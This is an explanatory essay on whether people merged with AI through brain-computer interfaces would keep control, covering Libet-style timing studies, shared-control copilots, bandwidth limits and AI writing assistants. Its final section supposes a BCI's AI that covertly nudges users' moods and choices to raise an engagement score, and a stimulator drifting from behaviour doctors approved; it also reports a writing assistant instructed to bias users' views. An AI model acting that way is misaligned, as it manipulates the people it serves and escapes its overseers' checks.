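In *Time of conscious intention to act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked five people to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. The researchers used scalp electrodes to measure the readiness potential, a slow voltage change that starts before voluntary movements, and averaged the recordings over 40 movements at a time.

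In Benjamin Libet's research on unplanned movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but people reported feeling the urge to move only 200 milliseconds before. They also tended to report a weak electrical pulse to the skin 50 milliseconds too early, so Libet corrected the time of the urge to 150 milliseconds. The brain seemed to have started the movement well before the person knew about it.

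In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) argued that consciousness could still veto the movement during about the first 100 of the 150 milliseconds. In the last 50, the motor cortex is already activating nerve cells in the spine, and the rest of the cortex can no longer intervene. He had weaker evidence for the veto than for the early signal. Participants reported sometimes suppressing an urge to move, but his equipment saved a recording only when a muscle became active, so he had none of those occasions. In a separate test, people prepared to move at a set time and then cancelled 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. A large readiness potential still built up, which suggests that they really had been preparing, although cancelling on request is not quite the same as changing one's mind.

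The veto might itself begin unconsciously, like the urge. Libet replied that nobody had shown this, and he rejected the suggestion that an unconscious veto would still be the person's free choice. That suggestion is more plausible for a hybrid, because a veto that began unconsciously in the user's brain would still come from the user and not from the AI. But a verbal self that said "I stopped it" might only be narrating.

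### Is the early signal a decision?

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the readiness potential is mostly not a decision at all. In their model, activity in the motor system fluctuates at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Over a short time Δ*t*, the activity *x* changes by:

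Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that pulls the activity back down. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, a little below the threshold, so the noise determines when *x* crosses it.

Researchers who study the readiness potential line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them, which selects stretches in which the noise happened to be rising. Share prices in the weeks before a record high would likewise have mostly been going up, even if each day's change had been random.

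Schurger and his co-authors chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and the same settings reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then played clicks at unpredictable moments and asked people to press a button as soon as they heard one. The fastest responses followed a slow build-up that had begun before the click. People could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict, so their motor systems probably happened to be close to the threshold when it came.

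On this account, the brain commits to a movement about 150 milliseconds before it begins, roughly when people report the urge to move. The person can still veto it after that. Schurger and colleagues compare the commitment to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, when someone quick enough could still remove one further along. They acknowledge showing only that the signal could be accumulated noise.

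If they are right, Libet's result is much less threatening to conscious control, but it points to a risk in building BCIs. The activity often approaches the threshold and falls back, so a device that treated every approach as an intention would sometimes carry out actions that the user had not decided on, even unconsciously.

A wrist flick is also a poor model for most decisions. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments that did not find the same readiness potential before more deliberate choices. A manager may consider a supplier's offer for ten minutes, and Libet's figures have little bearing on that deliberation. They matter more for the last step, when she sends the reply or a device sends it for her.

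### A duel with a computer

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested how late people can change their minds by having them compete against a BCI that tried to predict their movements. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes the game in detail. Ten players each had a button on the floor that they could press with a foot at any time. They won a point if they pressed it while a light on the screen was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red.

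In the first stage, the light turned red at random times, and players won about two-thirds of the rounds. Then a BCI trained on their scalp recordings turned the light red when it detected that they were about to move, and players won only about a third. In about 20% of rounds they pressed the button despite the red light, and in about 15% they started to move but stopped before pressing it.

In most of the remaining rounds, the light turned red and the player's foot never moved. Some of these were presumably false alarms. But the researchers found a second, independent sign of movement preparation in these rounds, and it was absent when the light turned red at random. So in at least some of these rounds, the player was probably about to move and cancelled in time.

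Players could cancel if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. After that they could not avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop partway. *Probing for Intentions* describes another method, which put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds. Players needed some of the 200 milliseconds to see the light and react, so that figure measures how late a warning can come, and the brain commits to the movement after that.

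The players had two advantages that the user of a hybrid might lack. A light signalled when to stop, whereas Libet's veto requires the person to decide to stop without a cue. The players could also still cancel while their foot was moving toward the floor. If the BCI had pressed the button itself as soon as it predicted a press, the player could not have cancelled it. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such early signals to trigger critical actions, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

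The same researchers had 18 people in a driving simulator follow a car that sometimes braked hard. They estimated that a system reading the driver's brain and muscle activity could begin braking about 130 milliseconds sooner, shortening the stopping distance at 100 kilometres an hour by nearly four metres. That could prevent a crash, but it could also commit the car to braking when the driver was about to realise that it would be better to swerve.

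### When a device knows first

How much a BCI shortens the time for a veto depends partly on where in the brain it reads. The motor cortex is the last part of the brain to handle a command before it goes down the spine, so a device there might be expected to detect an intention no sooner than the person does. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, tested this with the paralysed man whose implant and sleeve Serino and colleagues had studied. He squeezed a ball whenever he liked and used a clock like Libet's to report when he had intended to.

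On average, firing in his motor cortex rose clearly 14 milliseconds after the moment he reported intending to move. The researchers describe the two as largely coinciding because the uncertainty was about 120 milliseconds either way. The decoder, which combined signals from many neurons, picked up the intention earlier. At 1.1 seconds before the hand moved, its output began to distinguish intended movements from ones the sleeve imposed, while he placed his intention about 0.6 seconds before the movement.

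His sense of timing was inaccurate, though. He placed his hand movements and a tone that followed them roughly half a second too early. If he placed his intentions equally early, the firing began well before he felt them and only seemed to coincide with them because of his error. He also placed his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier when the researchers secretly kept the sleeve from moving his hand than when it moved, so his report of when he had intended to act depended on what happened next. Noel and colleagues caution that his injury and training may have changed his sense of time.

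*Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, Maoz's talk summary hosted by the Weizmann Institute, describes recordings from inside the motor cortex during a competitive task. A computer could reliably detect a commitment to act about 250 milliseconds before the movement. Participants said they were already aware of their decision by then, which leaves a little time to cancel. But they had only a limited ability to change their motor-cortex activity when it would have helped them in the contest, so a user might find it hard to hide a half-formed intention from a device monitoring for it.

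A device that reads brain signals further from the muscles can detect an intention well before its user consciously tries to act. Nancy Smith had enjoyed playing the piano until a car crash in 2008 paralysed her from the neck down. Years later, surgeons gave her an implant that included electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. She imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, and the system pressed the keys. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* quotes her as saying "the keys just automatically hit themselves". According to Richard Andersen, who led the trial, the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

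To find out why, Andersen's group recorded brain activity in Smith and another paralysed participant while they shrugged a shoulder or tried to squeeze a hand at a time of their choosing (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Implicit mechanisms of intention*). As in Libet's work, activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the moment participants said they felt the urge to move. But it had started to change much earlier, as soon as they learned which movement to make.

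Smith then did a version of the task in which she could decide to skip a trial before she knew which movement it would involve. She took part in about 65% of 286 trials. The cue set off activity specific to the movement when she had decided to take part, but that activity was missing or soon died away when she had decided to skip. Aflalo and colleagues conclude that the early activity follows from a conscious choice to do the task, much as someone who decides to drink some coffee doesn't have to think about the muscles that lift the cup.

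Smith therefore steered the tune, but perhaps not each note. She chose to play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", and if she had chosen another tune, the system would presumably have pressed other keys. But if she had changed her mind about a note at the last moment, the key might already have gone down, whereas an ordinary pianist could still have held back a finger.

The researchers largely fixed the problem with a decoder that accounted for how the activity developed over a trial and waited until she meant to move. Engineers can therefore set the delay between intention and action, and they may be under pressure to make it short. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, told Scientific American that AI has added a "dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. He wondered whether people who gave up some control would find the resulting actions alien or "just begin to feel that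 that was what they wanted".

In unpublished work, researchers at Synchron, another implant company, detected an error signal in a user's brain just before the user picked the wrong option on a screen, and slightly before the user knew about the mistake. Tom Oxley, the company's chief executive, says the system could use the signal to correct mistakes automatically, which would be faster but would mean acting on the user's behalf. It could instead pause and ask, something like the red light in the duel but switched on by the user's own brain. The signal would presumably help only when the user had a right answer in mind, such as when aiming for one button and about to hit another.

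### A time budget

A hybrid's AI might also act far too often for anyone to keep up. A person can review its actions one by one only if the AI waits long enough before each one and takes few enough of them.

The wait between an AI's choice and its action has to be at least as long as the person needs to stop it. Drivers in an emergency can easily take about a second to slow the car after seeing a hazard, even though they are already watching the road. If an AI sent each message 200 milliseconds after choosing it, a user who needed a second to react could not stop any of them, even if the AI sent only one a day.

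Suppose the AI does wait. If it takes *N* consequential actions an hour and each needs *t* seconds of review, someone who does nothing else can review this fraction of them:

*f* = 3,600 / (*N* × *t*), up to a maximum of 1

The table uses invented rates and two review times. One second is about right for an emergency stop when the problem is obvious. Thirty seconds is a guess at how long it takes to read a short message and think about whether to send it.

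| Consequential actions per hour | Share reviewed at 1 second each | Share reviewed at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 600 | 100% | 20% |
| 6,000 | 60% | 2% |
| 60,000 | 6% | 0.2% |

These are upper limits, since few people would want to spend the whole day approving things. A user who spent six minutes an hour on reviews could check only 2% of 600 messages. The AI could wait for approval every time, but then it could take no more than 120 such actions an hour, and people who had merged with an AI to keep pace with faster machines would lose most of the speed.

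A user can oversee more of an AI's actions by approving plans instead of individual actions. Suppose the AI takes 6,000 actions an hour and groups them into plans of 500. The user can read all 12 plans in 36 minutes, at three minutes each. Every action then belongs to a plan the user has approved, compared with the 2% they could have reviewed individually. But they haven't seen the actions themselves. If one in a thousand departs from its plan, six an hour will go wrong without the user having had a chance to stop them.

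The user could instead set limits, such as a maximum payment or a list of people the AI may write to, and review only the actions that fall outside them. If 1% of the 6,000 actions do, the user would have 60 to review each hour, which would take half an hour at 30 seconds each. This works only if something other than the user's attention enforces the limits and the user has thought of the right ones. A list of permitted recipients, for example, would not stop a tactless message to a colleague on it.

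Smith's case suggests that controlling a hybrid through plans would not be so strange. People already control their own bodies largely this way, by choosing what to do and leaving the details to processes they can't observe. This works because the processes that carry out a decision to drink coffee, for example, have little scope to do anything else. An AI that turned "deal with this offer" into a series of messages would have much more room to do something the user didn't want.

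### Noticing that something is wrong

Even with enough time, a person will use a veto only if they see a reason to. The chance of stopping a wrong action is roughly the chance of reviewing it multiplied by the chance of noticing the problem. In the supermarket study, shoppers noticed at most half of the swaps, even between very different jams. If a user reviewed 20% of an AI's actions and noticed half of the errors among them, they would stop one in ten errors. The detection rate may be different for emails than for jam, and someone checking for errors should do better than a shopper who suspects nothing. But more time for review would not help users catch errors that looked right to them.

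Approving plans doesn't remove this difficulty, because the user still has to spot the bad step, and that is harder when the plan covers 500 actions.

A veto is most useful against an action that is slow, rare and plainly against the user's wishes, such as an AI preparing to sell their house. Even a veto the user never exercises can give them control. If they let the sale go ahead but would have noticed and stopped it had they wanted to keep the house, their intention affected the outcome. But if they would not have noticed the sale, the veto gave them no control over it.

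Stopping one action also doesn't cause another. If the manager blocks the AI's refusal because she wants to accept the offer, the supplier hears nothing, and she still has to get an acceptance sent before the offer lapses. She can't veto an omission either, such as a better offer that the AI never mentioned. And if she relies on the AI to flag the actions that need her attention, she can veto only those it flags.

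## How control is divided in today's AI-assisted brain-computer interfaces

Many AI-assisted BCIs use shared control, in which a person's signals and an AI's inferences jointly determine what a device does, often many times a second. These systems never pause before an action to give the user time to veto it. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that a robotic arm may start moving towards a likely object before its user has given a precise command. The user could then object only after part of the movement had happened.

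### From the scalp to the cursor

*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared-control system built at the University of California, Los Angeles. The user wears a cap of electrodes that record brain activity through the scalp (EEG). Twenty times a second, a neural network analyses the latest second of the recording and estimates which of four actions the user is performing or attempting. One participant, whose legs were paralysed, tried to move his left leg to send a cursor left, his right leg to send it right and both legs to send it up, and he kept still to send it down. The other three, who were not paralysed, actually moved their hands or feet.

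A Kalman filter then converts the network's output into a velocity for the cursor, smoothing noisy measurements by combining each one with an estimate based on earlier ones. In an ordinary BCI, that velocity would move the cursor directly. The UCLA system adds an AI copilot, which adjusts the movement according to where the user seems to be going.

In the cursor task, the copilot used only the cursor's positions, its decoded velocities and the locations of the nine possible targets, without access to the brain recordings or any camera images. It estimated how likely each target was to be the user's goal and pulled the cursor towards each one in proportion to that likelihood. The researchers had trained it in a simulation with artificial velocities, rewarding it for moving towards the right target.

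The cursor's movement therefore depended on both the decoder's estimate of which leg the man was trying to move and the copilot's estimate of where he wanted the cursor to go. The decoder could have learned to follow his eyes instead of the attempted leg movement, because people look where they want a cursor to go and eye movements show up in scalp recordings. The researchers prevented this by training the decoder on trials in which an instruction such as "left leg" appeared at a random place on the screen.

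### The blending rule

Robotics researchers often describe shared control with a simple rule:

*action* = (1 − *a*) × *human command* + *a* × *AI command*

Here *a* is the AI's share, from 0 for direct human control to 1 for full automation. *SAPS* (2026), a paper on robot control, credits the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa with formalising this kind of blending.

The AI's share of control usually changes from moment to moment. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) bases that share on the AI's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. If the AI gives a cup a 90% chance of being the goal and a phone 5%, the gap is 85 points and the AI takes a large share. If it gives them 50% and 40%, the gap is only 10 points and the user keeps most of the control.

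However, an AI that is confident but wrong in thinking the user wants the cup will pull hardest toward it while the user is reaching for the phone. The user may not know why the arm is resisting, because, as *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) points out, people usually cannot observe what the system takes their goal to be.

The user can have full control or none at the same value of *a*, so *a* does not measure who is steering. In the table, the user's command is −1 for left or +1 for right, and the cursor moves left if the blended result is negative and right if it is positive.

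| AI's command | AI's share, *a* | Result when the user wants left | Result when the user wants right | Does the user steer the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's | 0.9 | −1.0 (left) | +1.0 (right) | Yes |
| Always +1 | 0.9 | +0.8 (right) | +1.0 (right) | No |
| Always +1 | 0.3 | −0.4 (left) | +1.0 (right) | Yes |
| Always +5 | 0.3 | +0.8 (right) | +2.2 (right) | No |

The AI's share of the blended command does not by itself determine who controls the cursor. If the AI supplies 90% of the blend, the user still determines where the cursor goes when the AI's command matches the user's, but has no control over the direction when the AI always pushes right. Even with a 30% share, an AI can override the user if it pushes hard enough.

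What matters is how the AI's command responds to the user. Suppose *r* is how much the AI's command changes when the user's command changes by one unit. The user's total effect on the movement is then:

*effect* = (1 − *a*) + *a* × *r*

The user's effect is 1 when *r* is 1, whatever *a* is, and equals the user's direct share when *r* is 0. Even this number isn't enough to tell who steers, since it is 0.7 in both of the table's last two rows. To find out, one has to change the user's command and see whether the outcome changes.

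In a BCI, the human term in the rule is itself the decoder's estimate of what the user meant, and many decoders already contain an AI model. The speech implants described earlier, for example, use a language model to pick the most likely sentence. Setting *a* to zero would switch off the copilot but not the language model.

Some devices wait for a particular brain signal and then carry out a complete action automatically, rather than blending the user's commands with the machine's. According to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, these systems can outperform direct control, but users preferred more control. A 2026 editorial, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, describes a more flexible design by Douglas and colleagues, in which users can control a robot directly or just specify a goal. Giving the machine more autonomy greatly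 reduced users' workload without making the system less accurate.

### What the UCLA copilot contributed

The UCLA researchers tested their copilots on two tasks. In the first, participants had to move the cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his previous rate, according to the abstract of the 2025 journal article, reprinted by Special Education Today. The figure was 4.3 in the 2024 version. The other participants' rate slightly more than doubled in the 2024 analysis.

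The copilot mainly helped participants keep the cursor on the target once they had reached it. The median time they needed to settle on a target after first touching it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The copilot did not significantly shorten the time they took to first reach the target.

In the second task, participants used a robotic arm to move coloured blocks onto crosses on a table. This time the AI had a camera and used an image-recognition model to locate every block and cross. The participant guided the arm over the table. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, it picked the block up automatically, and when it came that close to a cross, it put the block down. In the blending rule, *a* was 0 until the arm came within that distance, and then it changed to 1.

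In the simpler version of this task, participants had to move one particular block to one particular cross. Without the copilot, they had to hold the arm near a block for four seconds to make it attempt a grasp. The supplement to the journal article, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, gives these totals:

| Participant | Successful trials without the copilot | Successful trials with the copilot |
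|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First participant without paralysis | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second participant without paralysis | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third participant without paralysis | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The harder task was to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man took about six and a half minutes with the AI's help and could not complete the task without it. He could correct mistakes, and 93% of his blocks ended up in the right place.

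These results are good evidence that the participants steered. The researchers chose the targets at random, and the copilots had no information about which one the participant had been given. With a different target, the participant would have attempted different movements, and the cursor or arm would have gone somewhere else. An AI that ignored the participant would have hit the right one of eight targets only about one time in eight. The participants directed the cursor or arm to the target, while the copilots determined much of how it got there and, with the arm, the entire grasp.

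The researchers also tried a copilot rule that relied more on guessing what the user wanted. In four of the paralysed man's seven runs at the harder task, the arm's actions depended on the direction he was moving as well as on which block or cross was nearest. Twice the arm failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. He could see these errors and had a chance to correct them, which he might not have had if the AI had been sending messages.

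Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at the Miguel Hernández University of Elche, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". That is consistent with the targets being random. He also notes that the study had only one patient and that the tasks were not meant to resemble daily life. The participants were also a selected group, because the researchers had turned away two other people with paralysis whose recordings did not yield four clear signals. Lee and colleagues warn that copilots that share control throughout a task may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

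In daily life, unlike in the experiment, people also aren't assigned random things to reach for. This matters for control because if someone nearly always wants the cup, an AI can do very well by fetching it whatever they signal.

### Eight targets and three bits

Information theory provides a way to calculate how much of a choice comes from the person. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely targets takes three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. One question might establish whether the target is on the left, a second whether it is in the upper half, and a third which of the remaining two it is.

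Suppose a BCI is so noisy that it can extract only the first answer, "left". Four targets remain, and the AI has to guess the other two bits. If the user picks those four equally often, the guess will be right a quarter of the time. If one of them opens the user's email and accounts for 90% of their choices on the left, the AI can choose it every time and be right 90% of the time.

Such a device would probably please its user, but whenever they wanted one of the other three targets on the left, they would send the same signal and get their email. The user controls only which side is selected. The AI fills in the missing two bits from what the user wanted in the past, which is often a good guide to what they want now but does not change when they change their mind.

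The UCLA copilot could not use this shortcut because the targets were random, so all three bits had to come from the paralysed participant. In earlier sessions without the copilot, he took a median of about ten seconds to hit each target, which is roughly 0.3 bits a second if one ignores the precision required. The copilot could combine weak signals over several seconds and steady the cursor, but its only information about his choice came from his signals.

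A person who supplies very little information can still have a great deal of control. Suppose the manager's AI prepares two complete plans for the supplier's offer. In one, it accepts and arranges the contract, payments and deliveries. In the other, it refuses and opens talks with a rival. Each plan might involve thousands of actions. The manager chooses between them with a single bit, and if she had chosen differently, her company would have ended up with a different supplier. She steered the decision, although the AI worked out almost everything else. (Choosing between two fonts for the letter would also take one bit. Bits measure how many possibilities a choice rules out, not how much it matters.)

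Her control still depends on how the AI arrived at the two plans. If there were 1,024 equally likely possibilities, choosing one would take ten bits, and the AI supplied nine of them by cutting the possibilities to two. If the plan she would have liked best was among the 1,022 it dropped, she could not get it by choosing between the two that were left. Letting her reject both plans would help, though she would need some reason to suspect that a better one existed.

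### Is bandwidth the obstacle?

Musk has long argued that people cannot merge with AI until the connection between them is much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that communicating through one's fingers is "just too slow". They think the main limit is in the brain.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates that people process information at about ten bits a second, whether they are perceiving, acting or thinking. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Slow fingers don't explain the limit, because a champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded takes in only about 12 bits a second while memorising the scrambled cube.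 A professional player of the computer game StarCraft processes about ten bits a second. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

If this is right, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second no matter how many electrodes he had, and Zheng and Meister suggest that he could just use a telephone instead.

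The exact number depends on what one counts. Their table gives 13 bits a second for listening to English but 39 for speech across 17 languages. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, found the argument convincing for conscious tasks but told The New York Times (2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits a second but points out that a device may have to record far more data than it passes on, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate.

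For people with paralysis, bandwidth is an obstacle. One implant that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, about a seventh of the typist's rate. A faster connection would let the user say much more.

Someone who can already type and talk has less to gain. A faster connection could carry things they had not decided to say, such as the confusion and annoyance that Conduit's headband is supposed to detect. That might improve the AI's guesses and let the nonverbal parts of the person influence what it did, but it would not let the verbal self make more decisions each second. If an AI's choices amounted to 1,000 bits a second, a person deciding at 10 bits a second could specify at most 1% of them, and a person deciding at 50 could specify at most 5%. The AI would have to fill in the rest from habits, rules or guesses.

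So Musk's claim holds for some patients but is mostly wrong about control. The manager with her two plans had real control over the decision through a one-bit connection, while an AI could receive every signal in a person's brain without acting on any of them.

Angle has a different reason for wanting more bandwidth. He describes a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and at the right hoop when a dog does. Each decision takes one bit, so a paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw. The player would still steer the ball to the correct hoop but would miss the fun of throwing it. In his view, AI copilots sacrifice "the fundamental human desire to be the driver in your own actions". Angle's company makes implants with high data rates, so he has an interest in this argument, but many people would surely agree with him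 about the basketball. His argument is mostly about what it is like to act, though, rather than who determines the result.

### Replies drafted by Grok

An AI that helps someone speak may also influence what they mean. Tangermann, in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, describes how Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, answers people on the social network X. Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, types through his implant and has used Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, to draft replies. He said, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

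Someone with an implant might want a chatbot's help because writing out a reply is slow. A 40-word reply has about 200 characters, or roughly 200 bits by Zheng and Meister's estimate. Writing it at the speed of the handwriting implant would take more than two minutes, and the other person may have moved on by then. If a chatbot offered four drafts, picking one would take only two bits. Scientific American reports that, with Grok's help, one Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak converses at a normal speed in a synthetic voice.

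The two bits would be enough to reject a draft that said the opposite of what the user meant, so the user could steer the gist of the reply but would have less control over its tone, examples or jokes. If none of the four drafts was quite right, they could edit one or write their own, but either would take time, so they might settle for the closest draft. Smith takes responsibility for the content without claiming to have composed it, which makes his description more careful than the manager's "I decided that".

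The ethicist Nita Farahany told Scientific American that a chatbot involved in everything a person says would probably have an outsized influence on them. "What you express, you incorporate into your identity," she said. Similarly, the choice-blindness researchers found that people moved towards opinions they had not originally held after arguing for them.

Angle asked whether people who cede control when brain data are limited or ambiguous will find the results alien or feel that they wanted them. An AI has to guess most in those cases, and users may not feel it intervene. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user, told an interviewer that if he lost his memory, he would not believe he had a chip in his brain. "I can't feel it," he said, according to Fortune (2025). He was talking about the device and not his actions, but his remark suggests that he would have no physical sensation when software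 stepped in.

### Evidence from AI writing assistants

Nobody has studied Angle's question in a large group of implant users. In the closest large experiments, people type on ordinary keyboards while an AI suggests how to finish their sentences.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others ran two such experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from an AI instructed to favour one side. When one participant typed "In my view", for example, the AI suggested arguing that the death penalty should be illegal on constitutional grounds.

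Afterwards, participants rated their own position from 1 to 5. Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that those who had used the biased AI were almost half a point closer to its position than those who had not. About three-quarters of them called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most were unaware that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

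The researchers could detect the influence because they had chosen which way the AI would lean and could compare people who had used it with people who hadn't, a comparison no participant could make. Half a point is an average, so some people's views may have changed a lot and others' not at all. The survey came straight after the writing, so the change may not have lasted. People who already agreed with the AI would have found it balanced even if it hadn't influenced them.

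People moved further towards the AI's position when they received suggestions as they wrote than when they read similar ones as fixed text. This fits the idea that people partly persuade themselves by putting an argument into their own essay. But people who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards the AI's position, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the suggestions drew their attention to one side of the question while they were still working out what to say. If so, looking only at which suggestions a user accepted would miss part of the AI's influence.

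Naaman's team had found a similar shift in an earlier experiment. He told AIhub (2023) that writing with the AI felt like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid" rather than being persuaded.

Studies of whether people regard AI-assisted text as their own complicate this apparently clear answer to Angle. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people felt less ownership of a text when an AI had suggested parts of it, even if they had asked for the suggestions and were responsible for the final draft. Earlier research reviewed in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) found that the less of a text people write, the less they feel they own it. Some users of *PeerPen* (2026), an AI tool for people who offer mental health support to their peers, felt more like proofreaders than authors when the system supplied the text. Another called the work "about a 50-50 effort".

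The two sets of findings may both be right. Writers can see a suggestion appear on the screen and remember accepting it, but they cannot see what they would have thought if a different suggestion had appeared. They may therefore notice when an AI supplies their words but not when it changes their opinion. This is a guess, because no single study here measured both in the same people.

The feeling of ownership is also easy to change without giving people more say. In *Who Owns the Text?*, ownership partly recovered, by about 0.43 points, when the AI imitated a sample of the user's earlier writing. The sample showed the AI how the person usually writes but not what they wanted to say this time. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes a study in which people felt more ownership when they worked an AI's suggestions into a text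 by hand than when the software inserted them automatically. A BCI trained on its user's speech might imitate them better than any writing assistant, and it could require a small mental effort before sending each message. Both features would probably make its words feel more like the user's.

People's claims about authorship don't always match what they feel. The same review describes people who had an AI write an entire postcard for them. They felt little ownership of the message but did not name the AI as its author. An implant user who says "I wrote that" may likewise be following the custom for signed messages rather than describing a feeling of ownership.

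The *PeerPen* user who described the work as a 50-50 effort felt most confident that it was their own when they wrote a response first and then used the AI to strengthen it. Naaman does much the same, so that he at least knows the initial idea is his. This would be hard for someone whose AI responded to half-formed thoughts, because a suggestion could arrive before they had finished thinking.

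## Whether merging would keep humans in control of a more capable AI

If people can mistake an AI's influence for their own thinking, a human merged with AI may end up only narrating what the AI does. The research on split-brain patients, choice blindness and the sense of agency isn't enough to show that this is bound to happen.

### The narration argument

The argument that a merged human would only narrate has five steps:

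1. People sometimes sincerely explain, as their own, actions and choices that they did not make.
2. The feeling of having caused an action depends on cues, such as a fitting thought beforehand and no other obvious cause, which can be present when the person did not cause it.
3. An AI merged with a brain would do many things whose causes its user could not observe, and those cues would usually be present.
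4. The user would therefore feel in control of what the hybrid did, and explain it as their own doing, whether or not they had steered it.
5. So the user would not steer the hybrid but only narrate what it did.

There is good evidence that people sometimes explain choices they did not make. The claim needs the word "sometimes" because choice blindness varied a great deal with what people were choosing between.

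The cues behind the feeling of control are also reliable only some of the time. They misled the volunteers with the fake virtual hand, but the paralysed man with the implant and sleeve usually denied that a movement was his when all his feedback was reversed. The feeling seems reliable when someone expects a definite result and soon learns whether it happened.

The third step is a forecast about machines nobody has built. It might fail if the AI announced its own decisions, since players who heard a computer announce its random choices mostly denied having caused them. But Musk wants a layer that feels like part of the user, so the forecast is reasonable for the kind of merger he proposes. If it is right, users would often feel in control of things they had not steered.

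The last step does not follow, because people who steer also feel in control. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exact:

*odds of steering after the claim* = *odds before* × *P*(claims control | steers) / *P*(claims control | does not steer)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the manager steered the refusal of the supplier's offer. If users claim control 95% of the time when they steer and 90% when they don't, hearing her say "I decided that" raises the probability to about 51%. In the paralysed man's first experiment, those rates were about 94% and 5%, so the same claim from him would have raised the probability that he steered from 50% to about 95%.

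A merged human's claim that she steered the AI is almost worthless as evidence, because she would probably say the same if she had only narrated what it did. But that is no reason to think she didn't steer it.

The part of the argument that survives is still awkward for people who recommend merging, because feeling that the AI "would be you" could not reassure anyone that the person was in charge. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) draw the same distinction between feeling in control and being a cause of what happens. They warn that AI could reduce people's real power while leaving the feeling intact. To show that it probably would, they need a separate argument about what AI systems learn when developers train them to satisfy human preferences.

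### What a loss of control would require

Whether a user would fail the steering test depends on the AI's abilities, its goals and how it can affect the user.

A more capable AI can weaken or strengthen its user's control. It can act on more occasions without help and predict when its user will object, but it can also work out more accurately what the user means and then do it. The paralysed man at UCLA could not complete the block task until a copilot helped him, which increased his control over the blocks. So an AI's greater capability doesn't by itself remove the human's influence.

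The AI's aims also have to be able to differ from the user's, though this requires no malice. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a BCI whose AI maximises something like speed or engagement. The AI might learn to nudge its user's moods or choices in ways that raised its score, and the user might fail to notice or might find reasons for the results, as in choice blindness. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a more mundane way for this to happen. An adaptive brain stimulator keeps updating its own rules after doctors have approved it, so it could drift away from the behaviour they checked without any obvious fault. Neither the patient nor the doctor could inspect it to see why it had delivered a particular pulse.

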